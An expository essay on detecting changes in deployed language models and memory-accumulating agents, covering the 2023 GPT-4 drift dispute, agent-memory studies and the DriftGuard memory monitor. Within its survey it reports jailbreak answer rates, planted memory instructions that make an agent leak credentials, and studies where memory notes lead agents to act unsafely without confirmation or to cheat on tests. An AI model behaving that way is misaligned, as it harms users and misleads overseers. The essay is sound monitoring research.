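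Many endpoints don't return probabilities, so the same group developed a test that needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model's reply alternates between the two, and even a tiny change in its weights can make it favor one. They monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, using up to five such prompts per endpoint and collecting three replies to each prompt per day, and found lasting changes at eight endpoints.

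The provider's public changelog confirmed one of the eight. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. The test caught what was quite possibly a capability gain, but switching to a worse model could have produced the same alarm, so users had to find out elsewhere whether the new model was better.

These tests can detect a change in a model even when the prompts are unrelated to it. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on code and asked it to continue Wikipedia passages, and their test still detected the training more than half the time. The test with near-ties often detected a single step of further training. If retraining made the support agent's model better at finding security flaws, a test with harmless prompts would probably raise an alarm, even though nobody scores that skill.

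The agent's notes affect a reply only when the agent consults them, and a prompt such as "x" gives it no reason to. Unless the agent loads its notes into every request, its replies to such prompts would stay the same as the notes grew. The fixed set of prompts would have to include technical problems that lead the agent to consult its notes, and an alarm would still not show whether the notes had helped.

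The most recent test covers models in use in late 2026. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour, then compare how often it gives each answer with the frequencies recorded from a trusted endpoint. Each audit uses five such prompts, asked 50 times each, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audits correctly distinguished the same model from any of 15 others more than 99.5% of the time.

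Harmless changes in settings also raised alarms. When Miao and colleagues made minor changes, such as adding a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models often failed after some of these changes. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona or a preference for the last option. Miao and colleagues state that the test alone cannot distinguish a new model from a change in how the provider runs the existing one, such as adding tools or document retrieval.

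However, these tests can sometimes identify the replacement model. If the operator has stored records for the likely candidates, the method picks the one that best fits the answers. In simulations with 15 candidates, it chose correctly 98% of the time with only five answers per prompt. The operator can then look up how the old and new models compare on published benchmarks, which is the closest these tests come to showing whether capability rose or fell. This doesn't work for a privately retrained model, or a familiar one with months of new notes, because there is no stored record to match.

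The size of the difference between two models' outputs is only a partial guide to how much their accuracy differs. For pairs of Llama endpoints on a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the absolute accuracy gap, which doesn't show which model did better. Some pairs had a large MMD because both models failed almost every problem, but in different ways. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues see their test as a cheap first stage that can run constantly and prompt a fuller investigation. For the support agent, though, an alarm triggered by the letter "x" doesn't indicate that the investigation should include security tasks.

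## The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse

A dispute in 2023 showed how misleading scores can be when the old and new versions of a model are given the same tasks. Operators would naturally make this comparison once they know that a model has changed.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), users were complaining on the company's forum by May that it struggled with things it had previously done well. On 13 July Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied that GPT-4 had become dumber and suggested that heavy users were noticing flaws they had missed earlier. Within days, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported figures that seemed to prove the users right.

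### The first results

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and did the same for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A snapshot is a frozen version of a model that developers can call through OpenAI's API. Both snapshots of each model received the same prompts at a low randomness setting, so a large difference in the replies had to come from the model.

In the mathematics test in the first version of the paper, from July 2023, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with a prompt to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

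The coding test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The researchers sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge and counted it as "directly executable" if it ran and passed the tests. The share of directly executable replies fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5. The July version and the October revision report the same figures.

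Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the three researchers, called that an oversimplification and said it was very hard to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

### A test with only one right answer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero, though neither could recognise a prime.

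Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed from "composite" to "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed. In their view, the models mostly produced what looked like a calculation without doing one. The March version of GPT-4 would list every divisor it needed to check, then state that none of them worked.

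The October 2023 revision of the paper cites this critique and adds 500 composite numbers to the test. On the balanced set of 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the scores on primes are the same as in the July version, subtraction gives the scores on composites.

| Version | Primes (July paper) | Composites (calculated) | All numbers (October paper) |
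|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 91.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

A test made up only of composites would have shown GPT-4 improving from 70% to near perfection between March and June.

The revised figures also complicate the critique, because a model that got 70% of composites right wasn't calling everything prime. The two teams probably got different results because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit wouldn't show that a number was composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84%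 on the balanced test, which is what GPT-4 scored in March.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its step-by-step answers from March and found that the logic was mostly sound and seven of the conclusions were correct. But a score of 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes, so the later fall is also weak evidence that it lost that ability.

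GPT-4 had largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The revised paper shows how much this mattered with a second mathematics test, in which GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt included the instruction, but went from 27% to 32% without it, a small rise that could be chance.

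### Correct code in the wrong format

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the coding test because it didn't check whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them properly. The judge could not run a reply that contained these marks, so it rejected the reply even if the program was correct.

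For the revision, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again.

| Version | Passed as written | Passed after clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

On the cleaned-up programs, GPT-4's score rose 18 points instead of falling 42. With only 50 problems, the rise may be partly luck, since two independent samples from an unchanged model would differ by that much about 6% of the time. Still, GPT-4 had probably become better at these problems even though its original score fell. DDM, the error-rate detector described earlier, would have raised an alarm on the replies as written but not on the cleaned-up programs, because errors fell there.

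The researchers still consider the formatting a problem, because the prompt had asked for code only and software that runs the replies directly would break. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost capability. In a talk that October, they said they had found no evidence that capability had degraded, but that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

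The two sides disagreed less than it seemed from the headlines. The paper's title refers to behaviour, and Matei Zaharia, one of its three researchers, confirmed that the team was not suggesting OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose.

### How a change of habit can hide a gain

Suppose the support agent decides whether a customer's crash report describes a real bug or a mistake by the customer. The operator tests it every month on the same stored reports, all of which describe real bugs. At launch the agent almost always answers "bug", so it correctly classifies 95% of real bugs but only 10% of customer mistakes. As its notes accumulate, it learns to tell the two apart and gets 80% of each right.

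| | Real bugs | Customer mistakes | Even mix of both | Score on the stored test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 95% |
| After some months | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent has become far more useful, yet its score on the stored test has dropped by 15 points. A one-sided test for decay would raise an alarm, and the operator might respond by deleting the notes that produced the improvement. Adding customer mistakes to the stored test would reveal the gain.

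Format can hide a gain in the same way. Let a be the share of tasks a system can solve, and h the share of those solutions that it delivers in a form the scorer accepts. Then

score = a · h

GPT-4's coding results fit this formula. In March, 52% of its programs were correct (a = 0.52) and all of the correct ones were in a form the judge could run (h = 1), so the score was 52%. In June, 70% were correct (a = 0.70), but only one in seven of those was in a form the judge could run (h = 1/7), so the score was 10%. The score falls whenever h shrinks by a larger factor than a grows.

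The score can also stay the same. If the agent goes from solving 60% of technical problems to solving 80%, while h falls from 95% to 71%, the score is 57% both times, so even a two-sided test on it would have no change to detect.

A change in how a model formats its answers can also look like a gain in capability. The revised paper includes a program that uses GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions that draw on several sources. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the later one. In the paper's example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read it because GPT-4 hadn't used the required format. It is unclear how much of the rise came from better research and how much from better formatting.

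Refusals lower h as well. Chen and colleagues asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, first plainly and then inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The June version of GPT-4 directly answered 5% of the plain questions and 31% of the jailbroken ones. GPT-3.5 answered 8% and 96%. If the support agent's developer trained it to decline more security questions, its score on a fixed security test could fall even as its notes made it better at finding flaws. An operator who wanted to measure that skill would have to find prompts that get past the refusals.

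Averages can also hide gains. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version could have corrected earlier errors on up to 4% of the questions while making new ones on up to 8.2%, for a net loss of 4.2 points. An operator who looked only at the average would not know which questions the model had started answering correctly.

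Finally, a fixed set of tasks can leave out the skill that improved. OpenAI told users in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that it had trained the June models to recognise when a request called for an outside function and to write the call in a structured format. None of the paper's eight tasks tested this directly, although the same training may have helped with the format in the Wikipedia task.

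### Whether any monitor noticed

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a paper on failures that monitoring misses, uses GPT-4 as its example of a silent update by a provider. Bajaj writes that developers using the API reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, though OpenAI had announced no update. According to the paper, forum posts revealed the change about 168 hours after it began, and no production monitor raised an alert. Bajaj cites no source for the incident.

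OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chen and colleagues used the March snapshot as the starting point for their comparison. OpenAI announced a new version on 13 June and described it as the first update to GPT-4. Requests for plain "gpt-4" would switch to the new version automatically on 27 June, but developers could keep the March version by requesting it by name. The update that the researchers measured was therefore public two weeks before it became the default.

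The timing of the complaints doesn't closely match that update either. Dupré's *OpenAI Vice President Denies They're Making ChatGPT Stupider* quotes forum posts from 3 and 14 June, both before the automatic switch. VentureBeat's *No, OpenAI did not make GPT-4 dumber, says product leader* describes similar posts on Reddit over "the last several months". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2023), many users reported a difference between GPT-4 in the API and in ChatGPT, which OpenAI adjusted regularly. Some users may have noticed changes to ChatGPT that were not in the API snapshots, and others may have noticed old flaws, as Welinder suggested.

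None of these accounts supports the figure of 168 hours, which is exactly one week. Calculating a delay requires knowing when the change began, and no report from 2023 gives that date. The claim about alerts is plausible but just as hard to check, because the reports describe people noticing changes through their own use and don't mention whether any monitor raised an alarm. Monitors may have missed the change, few developers may have been running them, or some developers may have received alarms and never written about them.

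Sources from the time support Bajaj's broader complaint about silent changes. The developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". On 20 July OpenAI added a note to its June announcement saying that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might get worse. It advised developers who needed stability to keep requesting a named snapshot, which it promised not to change.

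A simple monitor that tracked the length of replies, as Bajaj recommends, could have caught the switch in June. For any product that sent prompts like the prime questions, the fall from 638 characters to 4 would have been obvious. But a change in length did not show whether GPT-4 had become more or less competent. Its replies to the coding problems became 20% longer, partly because of the formatting marks that made them fail, while the code itself probably improved.

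Bajaj's definition of evaluation blindness also has a gap. It applies when a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal, so it would cover the support agent's unmeasured security skill only if the operator had already decided that gaining this skill counts as a failure.

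## Agents that improve by accumulating memory and skills

The support agent changes every time it writes a note. When a new task arrives, it searches its notes and adds what it finds to the model's prompt, so it can improve while the model's weights stay the same. No one announces these changes, whereas developers could look up the date of the June 2023 GPT-4 update because OpenAI announced it.

Agents store experience in different forms. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares four: a transcript of every command and its result, a reusable sequence of steps, a summary of what worked or failed, and a general insight that leaves out file names and similar details. Agents can also store programs they have written and tested.

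*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that stored programs for playing Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program for it and revised the program in response to error messages and events in the game. Once another copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the agent saved the program in a library. For later tasks, the agent retrieved the five programs whose descriptions best matched its plan and could combine them into larger ones.

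Wang and colleagues then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. With the library, all 12 attempts succeeded, after 19 rounds of prompting on average. Without it, 11 succeeded, after about 30 rounds. An operator who tracked only the success rate would have seen almost no change, although the library had cut the number of rounds by about a third. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts on its own but completed four with Voyager's library.

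### New tasks in a familiar setting

Some later experiments let an agent repeat the same tasks, which makes the gains hard to interpret. *XferAgent* (2026) reports that cumulative accuracy on 165 questions rose from 56% to 75% over three passes, but cautions that this does not show generalisation to unseen tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by scoring each task before the agent could learn from it.

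The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks in each environment came in random order, and the agent made 16 scored attempts at each task. After those attempts, the system could add a transcript of one, with the grader's feedback, to the prompt for later tasks. They repeated this with five different task orders. The table shows average success for the best of four storage rules. That rule kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones when the space was full.

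| Environment | Tasks | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues in one code repository | 22 | 13.4% | 33.4% |
| Managing files through an app's interface | 21 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 53.2% |
| Repairing queries to a financial database | 44 | 28.5% | 32.7% |
| Average of the four | | 28.8% | 49.4% |

The other three rules also helped on average, reaching 43.5% to 47.9%. These averages include the earliest tasks, when the memory was empty or nearly so, so they may understate the agent's final performance. The weights stayed frozen in all of these runs.

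Mirtaheri and colleagues also examined how the agent worked. With memory, it searched the code less, surveyed the laboratory less and almost stopped looking up the apps' documentation. Its attempts became shorter, and this held among successful attempts alone. But it also skipped checks it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running a single exploratory query, and both correct and wrong submissions became more common.

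Moving the memory to a different environment had mixed effects. Transcripts from each of the other three environments improved performance on the code repository but reduced it on the file-management tasks. The agents that collected these transcripts had also been updating their weights, but the researchers gave the transcripts to the original model. They used only one agent per environment and storage rule, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, though the direction was the same for both rules.

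### Notes from other kinds of task

Kim and colleagues focused their experiment on transfer. They tested GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks, and for each one they removed every memory from that benchmark. The agent received the three remaining memories that best matched its task. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | No memory | Transcripts | General insights |
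|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 91.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 47.0% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repository issues) | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 31.5% | 27.0% | 36.0% |
| ReplicationBench (scientific code) | 11.1% | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 66.7% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
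| Overall | 52.3% | 53.4% | 56.0% |

The overall gain from general insights is 3.7 points. The percentages are consistent with 491 tasks, of which the agent solved 257 without memory and 275 with insights. On MLGym-Bench they are consistent with only 12 tasks, so the 8.3-point gain there amounts to one more task solved. Luck may also explain part of the overall gain, but two other models improved as well, by 2.6 and 1.8 points.

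Transcripts transferred less well and lowered the score on two benchmarks. In one failure, the agent followed the commands in an old transcript step by step and hit an error because they did not suit the new task. Kim and colleagues also found cases where the agent relied too heavily on a remembered checking routine and missed part of the specification.

To find out why insights helped, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the tasks that the agent solved only with memory. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and writing a quick test afterwards. Specific programming strategies accounted for 5.5%. The support agent might carry over such habits from crash reports to a search for security flaws. It would also have detailed notes on the software it was searching, whereas the memories in the experiment came from unrelated tasks. The experiment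 therefore shows that transfer is possible, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the support agent's gain.

### When memory helps only with repeated cases

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reported a less encouraging result for transfer in a customer service experiment. Agents handled 97 simulated conversations with bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. In one condition, they also wrote a rule after each conversation. If they had failed, they received the correct sequence of actions before writing the rule. The agents went through the full set of conversations four times, finishing each round before starting the next.

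With these corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 cases in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Agents without memory showed no such rise. With feedback only on whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large improved from 5 cases to 14.

Late in the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other cases, yet first-round success was about the same as without memory. The agents improved mainly on cases they had met before. Tablan and colleagues suspect the benchmark is responsible, because each case depends on its own rule. They work for the company that makes the memory system, but this finding does not favour their product. They did not test the agents on unseen types of task.

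Stored material can also make an agent worse. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills, which are packages of instructions, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 87 tasks when people selected them. *SoK* (2026), a review of skills, reports that models scored 1.3 points lower on an earlier set of tasks when they wrote their own instructions than when they had none. Skills lowered performance on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39 points in the worst case. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skills helped less when agents had to search a large collection for the right one. A growing store is therefore a reason to test an agent, but weak evidence that it has become more capable.

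### What the support agent's logs would show

Suppose the support agent writes a note that the software's file importer crashes on very long names. When another customer has the same problem, the agent answers in a few steps instead of investigating again. After several hundred cases, its notes also cover the login page and the payment form.

The experiments suggest which entries in the operator's logs would change.

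| Logged quantity | Likely course as notes accumulate | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes stored and retrieved | Rises | More cases, duplicate notes |
| Steps and lookups per technical case | Falls | Easier cases, skipped checks |
| Technical cases solved | Probably rises, mostly for recurring faults | Easier cases, a more lenient grader |
| Mix of customer requests | Flat until customers react | Seasons, product launches |
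| Security flaws requested and found | Zero until someone asks | None while nobody asks |

The number of steps per case is a useful signal because it needs no labels and can change early. A two-sided detector such as ADWIN would probably raise an alarm if the average dropped from 12 steps to 7, but the alarm would not show whether the agent had become more skilled or more careless. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried training the weights on the agent's own attempts. This sharply shortened the database attempts too, while success went from 28.5% to 27.8%.

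Counting retrieved notes has a similar weakness, because the count would rise whether the agent retrieved helpful notes or irrelevant ones. An operator can compare success rates on cases with and without a retrieved note, but the two groups may differ in difficulty because recurring faults are more likely to have notes.

The skill at finding security flaws would first appear in the logs when someone asked the agent to find one. The agent might then combine notes on the importer and the login page that it had written for unrelated customers. An operator who records which notes each reply uses could notice that the agent was now using notes from crash reports for a different kind of request, but only after it had already used the skill.

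### How DriftGuard scores a memory

A monitor designed for agent memory might do better than one designed for fixed models. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector that estimates how individual memories affect what an agent does. The paper defines memory drift as a change in the agent's actions and results caused by a hostile or misleading memory. In its example, an agent that books flights retrieves a routine-looking memory containing an attacker's payment address, then leaks the customer's credentials while reporting a successful booking.

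Looking for suspicious text would not reliably identify the responsible memory. Another memory in the same example looks stranger but does no harm. DriftGuard therefore learns from experiments in which the researchers change one memory and rerun the agent:

1. Save the agent's state just before an action, including the memories it has retrieved.
2. Let the agent continue to the end with all memories intact.
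3. Return to the saved state and have a language model rewrite one memory, removing suspected harmful instructions but keeping harmless facts.
4. Run the agent to the end again under the same conditions and compare the two runs.

The comparison produces four scores, each 0 or 1. The action score is 1 if the agent's next action differs in its choice of tool, details or order of steps. The attack score is 1 if an attack succeeded with the original memory but not with the rewritten one, and the violation score works the same way for policy breaches. The task score is 1 if the agent failed the task with the original memory but completed it with the rewritten one. The researchers run each comparison three times and take the majority result for each score.

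Rerunning the agent for every memory would be too slow during live use, so Pan and colleagues train a smaller model to predict the four scores from information available before the agent acts. DriftGuard takes the highest predicted score as the memory's risk. If that risk exceeds a threshold, DriftGuard has the memory rewritten before the agent proceeds.

DriftGuard works well against the attacks it was tested on. On one benchmark, instructions planted in memory succeeded 47% of the time without a defence and 5% with DriftGuard. The agent also completed more of its legitimate tasks with DriftGuard, 77% instead of 48%. Detection was less reliable on a harder benchmark, where DriftGuard identified 55% of the memories that caused drift at a setting that also flagged 10% of the others. Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, identified 40%.

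### A memory that the task needs

The task score has a direction, as the four possible outcomes show.

| Result with the original memory | Result with the rewritten memory | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Success | 1 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 |
| Success | Success | 0 |
| Success | Failure | 0 |

The last row shows the pattern to expect when a memory gives the agent an ability it would otherwise lack. Pan and colleagues state that they do not count this pattern, because it is not evidence that the original memory did harm. A memory the agent needs to succeed therefore receives the same task score as one that makes no difference. Like the one-sided tests for rising error, the score suits its purpose, since a defence that flagged memories for being needed would damage the agent.

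The action score does not distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. A note that leads the agent to a better tool can change its next action as much as a planted instruction does. Because the overall risk is the highest of the four predictions, a high action score alone could cause DriftGuard to flag a useful note. The operator would then see a risk but no sign of an improvement.

Rewriting also makes gains hard to see. The language model has instructions to keep harmless facts, so it would probably keep a note that the importer fails on long file names. The agent would then succeed in both runs, and neither the action score nor the task score would show how much it relied on the note. The operator would have to delete the note to measure that.

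The results suggest that the stored memories matter for competence. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed on all three benchmarks. They treat this as a consequence of intervening too often. The rewriting probably also removed information the agent needed, although they did not measure what each memory contributed.

### Scoring the same comparison for gains

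An operator could adapt the comparison by deleting memories instead of rewriting them and counting changes in both directions. Let a be the share of tasks that succeed with the memory and fail without it, and b the share that fail with it and succeed without it. Then

success rate with memory − success rate without memory = a − b

because tasks with the same result in both runs cancel out. DriftGuard's task score records only cases of the kind counted in b. If a is 30% and b is 12%, the memory has raised the success rate by 18 points, but a score that counts only b shows harm in 12% of tasks and no benefit.

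Counting only a would also be misleading. In two independent runs, an agent that succeeds half the time regardless of its memory would, by chance, succeed and then fail on about a quarter of tasks, and fail and then succeed on about another quarter. The difference between the two counts is zero on average, which is correct because the memory has no effect. Using the same random seed in both runs, as Pan and colleagues do, reduces this noise but may not remove it.

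Benchmark designers already score memory in this way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system with its accumulated experience and again without it, on the same tasks. They define the gain as the difference in reward and divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

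Across six areas, including databases, sales forecasting and poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt performed best, with a gain of 25.4%, ahead of systems with dedicated memory tools. Asawa and colleagues also report that accumulated experience often made performance worse, which their measure records as a negative gain.

For the support agent, the operator would need a set of security tasks with checked results. A copy of the agent would attempt them once with its notes and once with an empty store, without writing new notes during the test. If it solved 27 of 50 with the notes and 4 without them, the difference would be 46 percentage points and the normalised gain would be 23/46, or 50%.

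Unlike most drift detectors, this comparison doesn't require the operator to have tested the agent at launch. As long as the model, tools and instructions are the same, emptying the store recreates the agent as it was before it learned anything, so an operator who first considers security months after launch can still measure the gain.

Finding the notes responsible is harder. Two notes that describe the same fault each appear to contribute nothing, because deleting either one changes nothing. If the agent has to combine two notes to see a flaw, deleting either one causes a failure, so each appears to deserve full credit. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses such interactions. The operator should therefore test the agent first with an empty store, and then with groups of related notes deleted.

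Like the reversed error-rate test, the comparison covers only the tasks the operator chooses. On ordinary customer requests, it would show nothing about security.

### What safety research on these agents measures

DriftGuard's focus on harm is typical of research in this area. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines an agent as self-evolving when its own experience updates something it will reuse, such as memories, skills, workflows or weights, and so changes its later behaviour. The support agent fits this definition.

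According to the survey, the usual measures are how often attacks succeed, how accurately a defence recognises them and whether it blocks them immediately. These scores do not show whether a defence removed the cause of an incident or only stopped that one incident. For example, if an agent has already turned a poisoned memory into a workflow, deleting the memory may leave the workflow in place. The survey found little research that repaired these later copies or retested an agent after it resumed learning.

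The survey recommends longer studies that follow stored information as an agent changes. These would come closer to detecting the support agent's new skill, because the survey notes that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely. But its list of safety properties (provenance, authority, scope, privacy, integrity and recoverability) does not include a rise in competence. Studies that followed this plan would test whether unsafe information returned, but not necessarily what else the agent had learned to do.

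In the survey's description of how agents evolve, an agent scores each possible update for usefulness and keeps the ones that score well, provided they pass a separate check for safety and permission. The score covers only what the current evaluator measures. If the support agent kept notes because they helped resolve technical cases, it would not have considered their value for finding security flaws.

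One recent study, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), does test the effect of memory far from the tasks that produced it. Agents did minor coding chores for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation, and wrote notes about this. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In everyday-life tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions without asking in 79% of episodes with a note and in almost none without one. Although the notes came only from coding, their effect was about as large outside coding as within it.

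Reading the notes would not have been enough of a safeguard. Liang and colleagues rated how far each note went beyond the user's original instruction, but the ratings did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Someone who read the support agent's notes might likewise recognise a list of software faults without knowing whether the agent could turn it into a working attack.

The same study shows how memory can produce a false gain. Liang and colleagues first had agents repair outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct. They then gave the agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Notes from the earlier repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5. An operator who counted passed tests would have seen Opus 4.8 improve by 45 percentage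 points.

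## Whether gains on measured tasks reveal gains elsewhere

A monitor that covers only scored tasks might still be enough if abilities improve together. An agent that had learned to find security flaws would probably also answer technical questions better. A two-sided test on those answers would then raise an alarm, and the operator could check what else had changed. This is a serious objection to the claim that drift detectors miss capability gains, and comparisons between models give it considerable support.

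### Common factors in benchmark scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis to these scores. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, and each later component is the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

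The share of variance that the first component explains shows how closely the benchmarks move together. If an analyst puts k benchmarks on the same scale and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

share explained by the first component = (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

If eight benchmarks were unrelated, the first principal component would explain 12.5% of the variance in their scores, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.8, it would explain 82.5%. Ruan and colleagues found that it explained nearly 80%, and that the top three components together explained about 97%. The first component is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, while the other two give more weight to mathematics and programming.

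They then used the three components, S₁ to S₃, to predict performance on tasks outside the original eight benchmarks. In slightly simplified form,

predicted success rate = σ(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Typically, they chose a and the weights b to fit 47 models trained with less computing power, then tested the formula on 30 models trained with more. It predicted fairly accurately how well the larger models would unscramble words and answer questions in Persian, although many of the smaller ones did little better than chance. Predictions from the amount of computing power alone were much worse. The same approach, fitted to weaker models, closely predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks. Ruan and colleagues also published some predictions in May 2024, and models released over the next four months fitted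 them well.

The formula requires other models' scores on the task it predicts, because a and b come from those scores. An operator with no security results for any model could not use it to predict security performance, although published results on similar tasks might be enough.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 and found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu also predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of those eleven scores accounted for 77%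 of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%.

Some estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first principal component explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. The next component separates out models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, most of which are versions of Anthropic's Claude. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises principal component analysis because the method treats all variance as shared between benchmarks and doesn't account for measurement error.

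Even so, the objection looks strong in the common case where a provider replaces a model with a newer one and scores on monitored tasks jump. The operator should then expect the new model to be better at many other things too.

### One system over time

The support agent's case is different because it is a single system that learns from narrow experience. Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across models because developers improved both over the years. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children aged five to fifteen, but vocabulary lessons don't increase shoe size. Epoch AI notes that data covering long periods inflate correlations between benchmarks, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

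Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every benchmark for release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. The adjustment lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero. A general factor therefore seems to remain among models of similar age. This favours the objection, but the comparison is still between different models.

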